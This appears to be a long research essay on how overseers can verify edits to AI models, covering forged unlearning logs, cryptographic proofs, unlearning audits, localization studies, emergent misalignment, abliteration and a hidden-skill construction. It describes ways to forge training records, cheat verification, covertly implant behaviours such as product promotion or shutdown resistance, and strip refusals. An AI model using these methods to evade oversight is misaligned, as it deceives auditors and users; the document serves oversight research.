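They also tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. To replace a batch containing an unwanted image, they drew random batches without it and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With 1,000 images per batch, the error was around one millionth. This is modest evidence, because they forged only a sample of individual steps in a tiny network, and they concede that a stricter verification scheme might catch this attack. The theorem shows that forgeable datasets exist, but not that a company could forge the log of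 a large language model. It is still enough for the logical point that a customer can't tell from a log which of two accounts is true if the log fits both.

I doubt many customers would accept that they have nothing left to complain about if other people's letters could have produced the same weights. The company picked those letters because they reproduce the effect of the customer's own.

The company could use the same reply to meet every deletion request without doing anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim about unlearning an outsider can audit is that whoever changed the model ran a particular procedure, and only if that procedure was designed so that outsiders could check it.

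### Deleting data and removing an ability

That conclusion concerns claims of deletion, which are claims about a model's history. Two identical sets of weights can have different histories, but they have the same abilities if the same software runs them in the same way. Whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't depend on which documents taught it. The argument from identical weights therefore doesn't apply to removing an ability. An overseer who has the weights has, in principle, everything that determines whether the ability is gone, even if finding out is hard in practice.

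Following the procedure is the best available evidence that data was deleted, but it is weak evidence that an ability was removed, because whoever modifies the model can follow the procedure exactly and still leave the ability in place. A company might truthfully say that it had retrained its model without 500 chemistry papers, but the model might have learned the same synthesis from textbooks.

Forging does threaten safety claims about training history, such as a developer's claim that it never trained on hazardous documents or that its training data contained nothing about travel insurance. The strict definition of unlearning, which compares the result with a model retrained without the data, has a related problem, because an unchanged model could sometimes satisfy it. If a developer claims that a model lacks an ability because the relevant data was left out of training, the overseer would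 do better to test for the ability.

### Proving that a procedure ran

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol that lets an outsider confirm which procedure a company ran without repeating it. The company uses a kind of cryptographic proof called a SNARK, which can show that a program run on secret inputs gave a stated result. It is infeasible to produce a false proof that passes.

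1. The company and its users agree on the exact procedures for starting, training and unlearning.
2. The company publishes hashes of the model, its internal state, the list of training records and the list of deleted records. It can't later swap any of these for something else without changing the hash.
3. After each round of training, it publishes new hashes and a proof that the agreed procedure turned the old state and the new records into the new model. The proof also covers the claim that no new record is on the deleted list.
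4. When a user requests a deletion, the company runs the agreed unlearning procedure, moves the record to the deleted list and proves that it did both.
5. The user receives a short proof that her record is on the deleted list. Every later proof must show that the two lists don't overlap, so the company can't quietly put the record back.

Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that a company could cheat in this protocol only by breaking the hash function or the proof system. The protocol also lets a regulator verify a claim about the weights and the data without seeing either.

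The proof leaves some gaps, two of which Eisenhofer and colleagues place outside its scope. The company could add the deleted letter again under a fake customer's name, which would make it a different record. It could also prove everything about one model and serve customers another. A third gap is that the agreed procedure may not remove all of the record's effect. One of the three procedures they tested subtracts the updates that the model made directly from the deleted record, but those updates had already influenced later ones, so some of the effect remains even though the proof is valid. Forging is also still possible, since a company could choose substitute batches first and then honestly prove that it trained on them. Thudi and colleagues expected that verifiable computing would need further controls on where the data came from.

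In 2022, proving a model's training took too long to be practical for anything but toy models. The proof took about four and a half minutes for a linear regression on 100 data points. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, it took 24 minutes, and checking the proof took nearly seven more.

Proofs take much less computation now than they did then, especially for adapters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per training step for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. At the rank-8 rate, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. A laptop can check the final 4.1-megabyte proof in under a fifth of a second. The modifier therefore does nearly all the computation, which suits a regulator with a small budget. Full fine-tuning takes much more computation to prove, because restricting the change to an adapter makes the calculation to be proved about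 ten times smaller.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) compares several systems for proving training. One of them, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds per step on an image network called VGG-11, or 102 days for 10,000 steps. The new system issues a "training-outcome certificate" for a much larger model in less time than earlier systems spend on a single step. Each system's figures come from its own model and dataset, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the speed-up. An overseer should also check exactly what the certificate proves, since a claim about the outcome of training may cover less than a proof of every step.

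### Testing a procedure by running it many times

A proof of execution is only as useful as the procedure. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test whether unlearning procedures do what their designers promise. The usual promise takes the form

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(reference model is in S) + δ

for every set S of possible models, and the same with the two models exchanged. The reference model comes from a procedure that never uses the forget set. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody can tell the two apart. With δ at zero and ε at 0.7, no outcome is more than about twice as likely for one as for the other.

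In one version of the audit, Sarmasarkar and colleagues set aside 4,500 images from a standard collection. In each run, they trained a network on a random half of these images and the rest of the data, then applied the unlearning procedure to that half. The auditor saw only the resulting model and had to pick out 1,500 images that had been unlearned and 1,500 that had never been used in training. After perfect unlearning, she would be right about half the time. The further her accuracy rises above that, the larger ε must be, and a theorem converts her score into a lower bound on ε with 95 per cent confidence.

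Methods with a mathematical guarantee that applied to the network gave low bounds, some near zero. Continuing to train on the retain set gave 81.5, and training to increase the error on the forget set gave 79.5. The highest bound, 142.5, came from a method whose designers had proved a guarantee, but the proof assumed a convex loss (an error surface shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks don't have. At 142.5, the formula allows one outcome to be about 10⁶² times as likely as the other, which is no protection. An overseer who had read only the theorem would have approved this method, even though it had the worst result in the test.

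A low bound is much harder to interpret. One guaranteed method scored about zero even when its designers' formula gave only an ε of 100,000, which is practically no guarantee. The auditor may have been too weak to detect what remained. Sarmasarkar and colleagues investigated this with simpler models, where they expected the audit to come closer to the true value. For a guaranteed ε of 5, the highest bound they obtained was about 1.5. The audit can therefore refute a claim of unlearning but can't establish one.

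The auditor also needs unusual access: the starting weights, the order of the data, and the ability to run training and unlearning repeatedly. The tests of methods without a valid guarantee used 50 runs to calibrate the guesses and 10 to score them. Those 60 training runs were affordable for a small image classifier and a model that predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, but would not be for a commercial language model. A result on one dataset also can't be assumed to hold on another, since the method that scored 79.5 on images scored 0.17 on Shakespeare.

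### A score for deletion

Most companies will offer something cheaper than 60 training runs. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a statistic that needs only the original model, the modified model and the two sets of examples. For a question x with a correct answer y of T tokens, it is

G(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ [log P₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log Pᵤ(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

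where P₀ is the original model's probability and Pᵤ the modified model's. If the modification lowers the probability of every token in the answer from 0.5 to 0.005, the gap G is 4.6. If it lowers them only to 0.45, the gap is 0.1. The audit score is an AUROC, here the chance that a random example from the forget set has a larger gap than a random one from the retain set.

Researchers tested eleven unlearning methods on a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors and judged each by four criteria. The modified model should no longer give the forgotten facts, should keep the others, and should have a high audit score. Someone who can only query the model should also be unable to tell which authors had been removed, because that would reveal that the model had been trained on their data. No method met all four criteria, and four methods met three of them. Three of those methods lost too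 much other knowledge, and the fourth, which teaches the model to say that it doesn't know, revealed which questions concerned removed authors.

A basic weakness of the score is that it depends on the order of the gaps but not their size. If every forget example had a gap of 0.02 and every retain example 0.01, the score would be a perfect 1, even though the model had forgotten almost nothing. One method came close to this in the tests on the smallest forget set. It scored 0.983 on an eight-billion-parameter model that still reproduced 72.5 per cent of the key words it should have forgotten.

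Tiwary and colleagues offer a remedy in two stages. The first, GapWiden, trains the modified model further to minimise

average of max(6 − G, 0) over the forget set + a penalty for gaps on the retain set

A gap of 6 means that the probability of a typical answer token has fallen about 400-fold. This stage trains the model on the audit statistic itself. Methods that needed more training to pass the audit threshold were trained until they passed, so a high score mainly confirms that the training reached its target. G also depends on one wording of each answer, and a model can assign that wording a low probability and still give the fact in other words. In the experiments, this stage also improved forgetting and retention on average, but it made deleted authors easier for an outsider to spot.

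The second stage, GapVeil, is meant to hide them again. The original model drafts an answer, and the system computes the draft's gap. If the gap is small enough, the user gets the draft. If not, the system bans the draft's content words and has the original model try again, up to three times. If every draft fails, the user gets the one with the smallest gap.

The original model stays in use and writes every answer, while the modified model only filters them. If a customer wanted her letters out of the company's systems, the company would still keep the model containing them and add a second one to filter its answers. On the eight-billion-parameter model with the largest forget set, the average retention score for other knowledge rose from 0.631 to 0.955. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because the model writing the answers had never unlearned anything. Tiwary and colleagues assume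 that the weights stay confidential, and warn that anyone who obtained them might use the widened gap to extract the deleted data.

The filter also lets some facts through. The original model had described one fictitious author's books as key resources in several academic courses. With both stages in place, the system still answered that institutions around the world use her works as textbooks. When asked about another author's awards, it made up a prize. If he were a real person who had requested deletion, the company would have published a false claim about him in response.

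An outsider also cannot check the score as Tiwary and colleagues define it, because the company computes it. For each method, Tiwary and colleagues calculate four versions of the statistic and use the one that best separates the two sets of examples. One method scored 1.0 on three versions and 0.0 on the fourth. An auditor with both models and both sets of examples could recompute everything, and should choose the version and the wording of the answers before seeing any results.

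### A checkable record and a safe result

A record of a change is checkable if an outsider can find out whether the modifier's account is true, but a true account doesn't guarantee that the model is safe, meaning that it behaves acceptably in use. A company could prove cryptographically that it ran an approved procedure on an approved forget set, and the model could still explain how to make a nerve agent. Even if a hobbyist who kept no records had produced a model that couldn't, the company's file would be much easier to approve, so a regulator could end up approving the more dangerous model.

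Records are more useful for refusing a model than for approving one. If the hashes don't match or a proof fails, the regulator knows that something in the account is wrong, even without understanding the model. Records also link test results to specific weights. If a laboratory records the hash of the weights it tests, an inspector with access to the company's servers can later confirm that customers are using the same file. After an accident, records can help investigators work out whether a false statement was a mistake or a lie.

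These checks would have made the railway engineer's fraud harder. If she had trained the change and had to commit to her dataset in advance, an auditor could have found the insurance examples in it. But she could have searched for innocent-looking data with the same effect, as Ye and colleagues did for threats and resistance to shutdown. The assistant would then still recommend the company's insurance, even though every hash matched and every proof passed.

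## Does editing the right place matter, and does a small change have a small effect?

An auditor who finds that two model files differ in a single matrix should be reassured only if the model stores the edited fact in that matrix and if changing a small part of the network has little effect on its behaviour. The case for confined changes depends on both assumptions, and the evidence for each is weaker than it looks.

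### Causal tracing, and the layers where edits work

Causal tracing is the name of the noise-and-restore method that Meng and colleagues used to choose a layer for ROME. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, measure how much of the lost probability each restoration recovers:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

Each p is the probability of the correct answer. In one of their examples, the model has a 0.923 probability of completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and noise cuts this to 0.001. If restoring the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect at those layers would be one half.

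If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the largest effects. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, already knew. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by the share of the possible rise in the false answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

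These percentages overstate tracing's failure a little. ROME averaged over 96 per cent success at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so success varied very little and there was little for tracing to predict. But they got the same result with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed four variants of the task to give tracing a better chance, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing effects were related to success in one variant, where the edit has to make the model give the correct answer despite the noise, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

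This is probably because tracing follows a fact through the network as the model recalls it, while an edit only has to change the output. An edit at any of several places in the network can do that, so success at one of them doesn't show where the fact is stored.

This undermines a common way of confirming that a method has found the right place. Researchers edit the place it picked, see the behaviour change, and conclude that the behaviour is located there. Unless they also edit other places, they have shown only that this is one place where an edit works. Kasliwal and colleagues also edited the lowest-scoring channels, and on one of their two models this worked nearly as well for some topics as editing the channels the method had picked.

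### Unlearning at a known location

Perhaps tracing is a poor way to find the right place to edit, and a better method would help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this on unlearning, using models with seven and eight billion parameters and 4,000 questions about fictitious authors. They worked with value vectors, the slices of an MLP's second matrix that carry each neuron's contribution to the output.

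They began with three published localization methods. Each picked the tenth of the value vectors that seemed most closely tied to the authors the model should forget, and unlearning could change only those. A randomly chosen tenth gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than any of the three, on both models and both measures. (In follow-up tests, one of the methods edged ahead of random choice on one measure and lost on the other.)

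That might only mean that the three methods are bad at their job. So Lee and colleagues decided for themselves where the model would store the facts:

1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the 3,600 questions that it should keep.
2. They chose a tenth of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the other 400 questions, changing only those vectors.
3. They made the model unlearn the 400 questions, once by changing only the same vectors and once by changing only a different random tenth.

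Four unlearning methods, two models and two measures gave 16 comparisons between the right and wrong locations. None showed a significant difference (every p-value was above 0.3), and editing the wrong tenth sometimes worked better. For one method on the Llama model, the score for the trade-off between forgetting and retention was 0.619 at the right location and 0.625 at the wrong one. With five runs per comparison, the experiment could have missed a small advantage for the right location, but it would probably have detected a large one.

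Lee and colleagues then considered whether the training signal was too indirect, since it was based only on the final answers. They instead trained each layer's MLP output to match that of the model from step 1, which had never seen the 400 questions. Training the wrong tenth matched those outputs about as well as training the right tenth.

The result is evidence against the claim that an edit must be made in the right place to leave everything else intact. But none of these measures would show whether the unlearned answers could come back. When unlearning changes only the wrong tenth, every weight that learned the 400 answers keeps exactly the value it had, and the model stops giving the answers because something else now overrides them.

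### LACUNA

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues published a test of this, *LACUNA*, in July 2026. They took 1,200 fictional people from an existing synthetic dataset and trained models with one and seven billion parameters on their personal details, including email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driving licence numbers. They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights in most of the network. Training text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. When each group had only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights, the models didn't memorise enough to be useful.

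Three of the groups supplied the details to forget, and the other three supplied the details to keep. Boglioni and colleagues asked whether each unlearning method had changed the weights that held the details to forget. They scored every weight, for example by how far it had moved or whether it had moved back towards its value before training on the details. A method's precision is the chance that a random weight that held those details scores higher than a random weight that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They tried several kinds of score and used the one that gave each method its highest precision.

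The researchers tested AlphaEdit, SimNPO and a localization method called MemFlex. SimNPO treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and can change the whole network. For OracleGrad, a simple method, they specified which weights held the details and allowed changes only to those weights.

| Method | Precision, small model | Forgotten email addresses still reproduced, small model (% of tokens) | Details to keep still reproduced, small model (% of tokens) | Change in general knowledge score, large model (points) |
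|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |

All figures are for unlearning email addresses. OracleGrad is precise by design, because it could change only the weights that stored the addresses. The best of the real methods reached a precision of only 0.515. SimNPO removed most of the addresses from the model's answers while changing weights almost without regard to where the addresses were stored.

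SimNPO also severely damaged the larger model's general knowledge, while OracleGrad and MemFlex hardly affected it. MemFlex had a precision of only 0.500, so limiting how much of the network may change seems to protect general knowledge even when the limits are in the wrong place. But MemFlex did damage knowledge closer to the target. The larger model's probability for the correct details it was supposed to keep was between 0 and 25 per cent after MemFlex, depending on the type of detail, and over 99 per cent after OracleGrad.

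Boglioni and colleagues tested whether forgotten details would return after they trained the unlearned models on other people's details. They counted how many of the 100 people whose details had been forgotten had any detail leak in 200 attempts. Email addresses leaked for many people with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer with SimNPO, and the fewest with OracleGrad.

There were exceptions. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driving licences, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model. The larger model leaked much less in general, and Boglioni and colleagues can't tell whether more details had been removed from it or their attack was too simple to extract them. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak the same people's details, which suggests that some details are hard to remove by any method.

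The experiment also lacks the control that Lee and colleagues used. OracleGrad is given the location to edit, but it also differs from SimNPO in its training objective and in how many weights it may change. To show that the location made the difference, someone would have to run OracleGrad on an equally large set of wrong weights and attack the resulting model.

Boglioni and colleagues write that knowledge localization "may not always be realistic" in ordinary models, and they suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data should confine it to chosen weights from the start. Even in their own models, the right place to edit is a set of individual weights scattered at random, which nobody could describe as a component with a function. An overseer could check an edit against a list of these weights, but she couldn't learn from the list what the weights do.

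### How the two results fit together

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing where a fact is stored, while Boglioni and colleagues found a considerable one. The strongest evidence for a benefit comes from a test that Lee and colleagues did not use. A method can stop a model from giving an answer by interfering at any of many places between the stored fact and the output, but it probably has to change the weights that store the fact to keep the answer from coming back.

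Studies of how unlearning changes a model internally support this reading. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that unlearning tends to create neurons that suppress the unwanted knowledge while leaving the neurons that carry it intact. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods barely change the vectors that encode a concept, but that directly deleting those vectors removes the knowledge and makes the model less vulnerable to attack.

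Location does seem to matter when researchers know it, at least for whether knowledge returns after an edit, but current methods don't find it. An auditor who confirms that an edit stayed within the layers identified with a localization method therefore learns almost nothing about whether those layers held the knowledge.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) do not accept that localization fails. In *CLUE*, they argue that earlier methods lump together neurons that do different jobs. CLUE finds one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, translates both into a logical formula, and uses a solver to sort neurons into those it can safely change, those it should leave alone, and those that both circuits need. It then trains the first group only to forget and the third to forget and retain at once. The researchers report more forgetting and less damage than other localization methods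 on hazardous biology, cyberattacks and toxic content, with fewer changed parameters. The idea is sensible, but the better results could come from the two-stage training rather than from finding the right neurons. Their evidence is the models' answers, and no one knows where those models stored the material.

### Where to store and where to intervene

Even when a method correctly finds where a fact is stored, editing somewhere else may work better. In *Storage Is Not Strategy* (September 2026), Qian, Hong and colleagues tested this by training synthetic facts into a seven-billion-parameter model through either its own weights or a low-rank adapter. Their locator was excellent at telling which route had stored a fact, with an AUROC of 0.981. But when they unlearned 36 facts by each route, the route that had stored the fact removed it better in only 17 cases.

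Unlearning through the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, but only about half of the facts were stored there, which explains the near-chance result of 17 out of 36. As with the layers in Hase and colleagues' study, one place worked best for nearly every fact. This shows that accurate localization doesn't necessarily show where to intervene. It doesn't show that location is irrelevant in general, because the experiment compared only two routes and used one unlearning objective.

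Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by what the planned update would do to them. For each group of weights g, they estimate the effect of a small unlearning step on four kinds of behaviour and combine the estimates:

score(g) = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted forgetting, R and P are the predicted damage to the retain set and to other protected behaviour, and N is the predicted change in neutral behaviour, which should be small. The constant ε only prevents division by zero. A group scores well if changing it is predicted to cause forgetting and little else, regardless of where the knowledge is stored.

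On questions about fictitious authors, a method built on this score beat nine of ten alternatives with one unlearning objective and all ten with another. It beat choosing weights at random by only 0.005 and 0.007 points, but it beat WAGLE, a well-known localization method, by 0.14 and 0.30. Random choice therefore did much better than WAGLE, and it also beat six of the other eight alternatives. This agrees with what Lee and colleagues found a year earlier.

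### Shared structure as an alternative to location

An edit's side effects may depend less on where the knowledge is stored than on how much its representation overlaps with others in the model. The formula for ROME's smallest edit suggests this, since the edit disturbs other facts in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the edited fact's key.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the overlap directly. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia. During one phase of training, articles on biology could change only a small set of reserved weights, and the rest of the network was trained to work without those weights. This phase ranged from none of the training to all of it across the six models. The longer it lasted, the further apart the models' internal representations of biology and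 other subjects became. They then unlearned biology with three standard methods, which used no information about how the models had been trained.

Under two of the three unlearning methods, the most entangled model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the models with the most separate representations did at the same level of forgetting. Under the third, it lost only 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped. The data and unlearning methods were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models.

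The effect may not come from entanglement alone, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. Their training also concentrates biology knowledge in reserved weights, so the least entangled models probably also have the most localized knowledge. The finding is still useful to developers, who can make a model easier to change safely before anyone knows what will need changing. It offers little help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

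### Small changes with broad effects

The edit that changed 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and multiplied its mathematics score by six shows that changing a small fraction of the weights can have a large effect. Rank, the number of independent directions a change can take, does not seem to be a better measure of how much a change can do. The best evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour on unrelated subjects.

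In the best-known case, researchers fine-tune a model on thousands of ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of harm in the examples. Afterwards the model sometimes gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some of these answers are misogynistic, and some express a wish to destroy humanity. In the original experiments, roughly 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to such questions were malicious.

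In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (July 2026), Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of different ranks for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, all on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code. They asked each model eight open questions unrelated to code, 800 answers in all, and had another language model judge the answers.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers (% of all) | Misaligned answers (% of coherent prose) |
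|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The adapter with the fewest directions caused the most widespread misalignment. Higher-rank adapters made the model answer more often in code, which can't be misaligned in this sense, so the right-hand column leaves those answers out. Misalignment still declines as rank rises. Fine-tuning every weight on the same examples gave a misalignment rate of 0.3 per cent, and the rate stayed near zero across four repeated runs.

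Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so the easiest way to fit the examples is to amplify a direction already present in the model's activations that is associated with malicious characters. A change with more capacity can learn the narrow skill without amplifying that direction. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation. The change in the model's activations pointed towards the malicious direction at rank 1 (a cosine similarity of 0.17), less so at rank 64 (0.05), and away from it after full fine-tuning (−0.10), even though full fine-tuning moved the activations about 1.75 times as far.

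To check whether the size of the update, rather than its rank, was responsible, they also repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the weights close to their original values. Misaligned answers stayed at about 1 per cent or less however strong the penalty, while the tendency to write insecure code, which the training was meant to teach, fell from 9.9 per cent to zero.

These results don't show that high rank is safe. In the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment stayed at or below about 2 per cent at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model on openly harmful medical advice produced about 22 per cent misaligned answers, compared with about 1 per cent for good medical advice. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest few directions of that harmful update, misalignment fell, and it rose again as they restored more. Cutting the rank of a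 finished update isn't the same as training at low rank, but an overseer who had concluded from the insecure-code results that higher rank means less misalignment would have been wrong here. The results also come from a single family of models, and some from single training runs.

A limit on rank or on the number of changed weights is therefore poor evidence of limited effects unless someone has measured those effects for the same model and kind of data. A more basic difficulty is that many different sets of weights can compute the same function, so measures of a change's size and location depend on which set the network uses.

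### An experiment for an ordinary model

Lee et al. and Boglioni et al. could test the right location only because they had chosen it themselves. To settle the question for an ordinarily trained model, researchers would need to find where unrestricted training stores new knowledge, without relying on the localization methods they want to test.

Researchers could continue training two copies of an open model on the same ordinary text in the same order, with every weight free to change. One copy would also see a set of invented personal details, and the other would see harmless text of the same length instead. The researchers could repeat this with several different orders and look for weights that differ between the two copies in the same way every time. Those weights would be the most likely places for ordinary training to have stored the details. Boglioni and colleagues have already trained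 models on fictional people's details without restricting the weights, so the experiment should take a manageable amount of compute for a model of a billion parameters.

The researchers would then run one unlearning method on the candidate weights, on the sets picked by the leading localization methods, and on random sets of the same size from the same layers. They would bring every version to the same level of forgetting before comparing anything else. Then they would measure how much a predetermined list of behaviours had changed, and how much further training it takes for the forgotten details to return. Repeating this with larger and smaller sets would show whether smaller changes do less damage.

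If the candidate weights clearly beat the random ones, ordinary models do have a right place to edit, and the results for the localization methods would show how close those methods come to finding it. If the candidates do no better, or if no weights differ consistently between the copies, an auditor who confirms that an edit stayed in the recommended layers should not treat that as evidence that the edit erased anything.

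## Can tests or proofs show everything an edit did?

If an overseer can't tell what an edit did from its location or size, she has to study how the modified model behaves. She can test it on chosen inputs or try to prove something about every input of a certain kind. Either way, she usually starts from a list of behaviours to check, and the edit may change a behaviour that isn't on the list.

### More optimistic about stocks

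Some developers publish "uncensored" versions of open models, made by deleting the direction in the weights that governs refusal. This edit, called abliteration, is supposed to change nothing else. Fafuła (2026) tested this in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, using a task unrelated to refusal.

Fafuła tested a Gemma and a Qwen model, each alongside its abliterated version. Each of the four models played the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether a stock on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall. All four read the same analysts' notes and debate transcript. Each model answered five times for each of 60 stocks in each of 18 weeks, which made 5,400 calls per model and 21,600 in all. The original models never refused a call, so abliteration had no refusals to remove in this task. Weekly stock movements are also close to a coin toss, so a consistent difference between two models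 reflects inclination rather than skill.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that predict a rise (percentage points) | +12.2 | +7.4 |
| Average stated confidence (scale from 0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Calls with the shortest time horizon (percentage points) | −0.24 | −42.0 |

Optimism rose in both models, whether the market rose or fell that week. The 95 per cent intervals for the rise are 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two models, so someone who had tested only Qwen would have expected the wrong change in Gemma. Gemma's average confidence barely changed, but the share of its calls with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16 to 30 per cent.

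Fafuła did not test a placebo edit, such as deleting a random direction, so the optimism might come from disturbing the weights in any way rather than from the loss of refusal. One publisher made both abliterated models, and the experiment covers one task in one language, Polish. These gaps make the effect harder to explain, but they matter less to an overseer, who has to decide whether to approve the model as it is.

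Comparing two models on enough measures will always turn up some difference, so Fafuła registered three predictions before the main experiment. Only the first, that abliterated models would be more optimistic, came true under the registered plan. The second was that the original models would more often state a confidence of 0.45 or less, but hardly any model ever did. After seeing the data, Fafuła chose a threshold of 0.60 instead, and the Gemma result at that threshold goes against the prediction. The third was that abliterated models would express less doubt in words. Fafuła had promised to fix the list of words in advance but did so only afterwards, and therefore reports that result as exploratory.

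An audit of the files also found that the abliterated Gemma model came with an outdated chat template, which garbled the standing instructions by wrapping them in brackets and code symbols. This would have spoiled the comparison, so Fafuła discarded that model's run and repeated it with the original model's template. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed with different tools. Its main finding, that abliteration removes low-confidence answers, did not hold in the cleaner comparison.

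### Letting a system look for the differences

Fafuła had to think of testing stock predictions. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a system that proposes the differences itself:

1. It groups a large set of prompts by subject, and both models answer the same prompts.
2. For each group, a language model reads 20 answers from each model and writes a hypothesis about how they differ.
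3. A second language model reads the hypothesis and an answer to a new prompt, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original.
4. The system keeps the hypothesis if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after the same kind of 5 per cent correction for false discoveries that Ong and colleagues used.
5. Another call to a language model sums up the themes that recur in the surviving hypotheses.

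One test case was a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, in which Pope and colleagues had changed ten facts with ROME. One edit changed Abel Seyler's last home to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Scores on a standard personality test, which compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", shifted by only about 0.015 on average. The system, however, confirmed an average of 41 out of 135 hypotheses on prompts about personality, and 37 out of 50 on unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. The edited model repeatedly brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception, even though the ten edits concerned only names, dates and places.

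The other edited model had been through training meant to make it forget Harry Potter. The system confirmed no hypotheses on the personality prompts and about 10 of 50 on the Wikipedia sentences, where the model more often left blanks or gave people the wrong roles. These differences were slight. The result on the personality prompts is reassuring because it suggests that the system doesn't report false differences when there is little to find.

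The control on false alarms covers only whether a hypothesis helps to tell the models apart, so a hypothesis that bundles several claims can pass when only one of them is true. The results also depend on which model does the scoring. When Pope and colleagues replaced that model, the average number of confirmed hypotheses per prompt set for the ROME edits fell from 29 to 14 with one substitute and 17 with another. Still, the method costs only about ten US cents per hypothesis in language model fees, so an overseer could afford to run it on every edit and treat the output as a list of things to investigate.

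Rare failures will mostly escape it. With N scored answers, the smallest AUROC that counts as a real difference is roughly

0.5 + z / √(3N)

where z is about 3.4 for the strictest threshold with 135 hypotheses. With 200 answers this gives 0.64, and halving the gap above 0.5 takes four times as many answers. Suppose an edited model misbehaves in one answer out of a hundred and is otherwise unchanged. Even a judge that recognised every bad answer would reach an AUROC of only 0.505, and by the same approximation it would need about 150,000 answers to establish the difference. A change that appears only in stock predictions would also go unnoticed unless someone had included such prompts.

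### An edit that passes 40,401 tests

More tests would catch more side effects, but *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves that, for a certain kind of tester, no number of tests is enough to show that a skill is gone.

Their example is a tiny network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1. Its first output, skill A, is positive when the first number is high, and its second output, skill B, is positive when the second number is high. An edit is meant to remove skill A, so that the first output is never positive, and to leave skill B unchanged.

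The network also contains three neurons that add a "tent" to the first output. If x is the first input and ρ(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the tent is

tent(x) = β[ρ(x − (c − w)) − 2ρ(x − c) + ρ(x − (c + w))]

All three terms are zero to the left of c − w. Between c − w and c, only the first term is nonzero, so the tent rises with slope β to its peak of βw at c. The second term then changes the slope to −β, and the tent falls back to zero at c + w. Beyond c + w, the three slopes, β, −2β and β, add up to zero, so the tent stays at zero.

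Uddin and colleagues also lower the first output everywhere by half the tent's height. In the original network this makes no visible difference, because the main neurons for skill A push the output well above zero whenever they should. The edit cuts those main neurons, which leaves

first output = tent(x) − βw/2

Outside the tent this is negative, so skill A seems to be gone. But within w/2 of c it is positive, and the skill survives.

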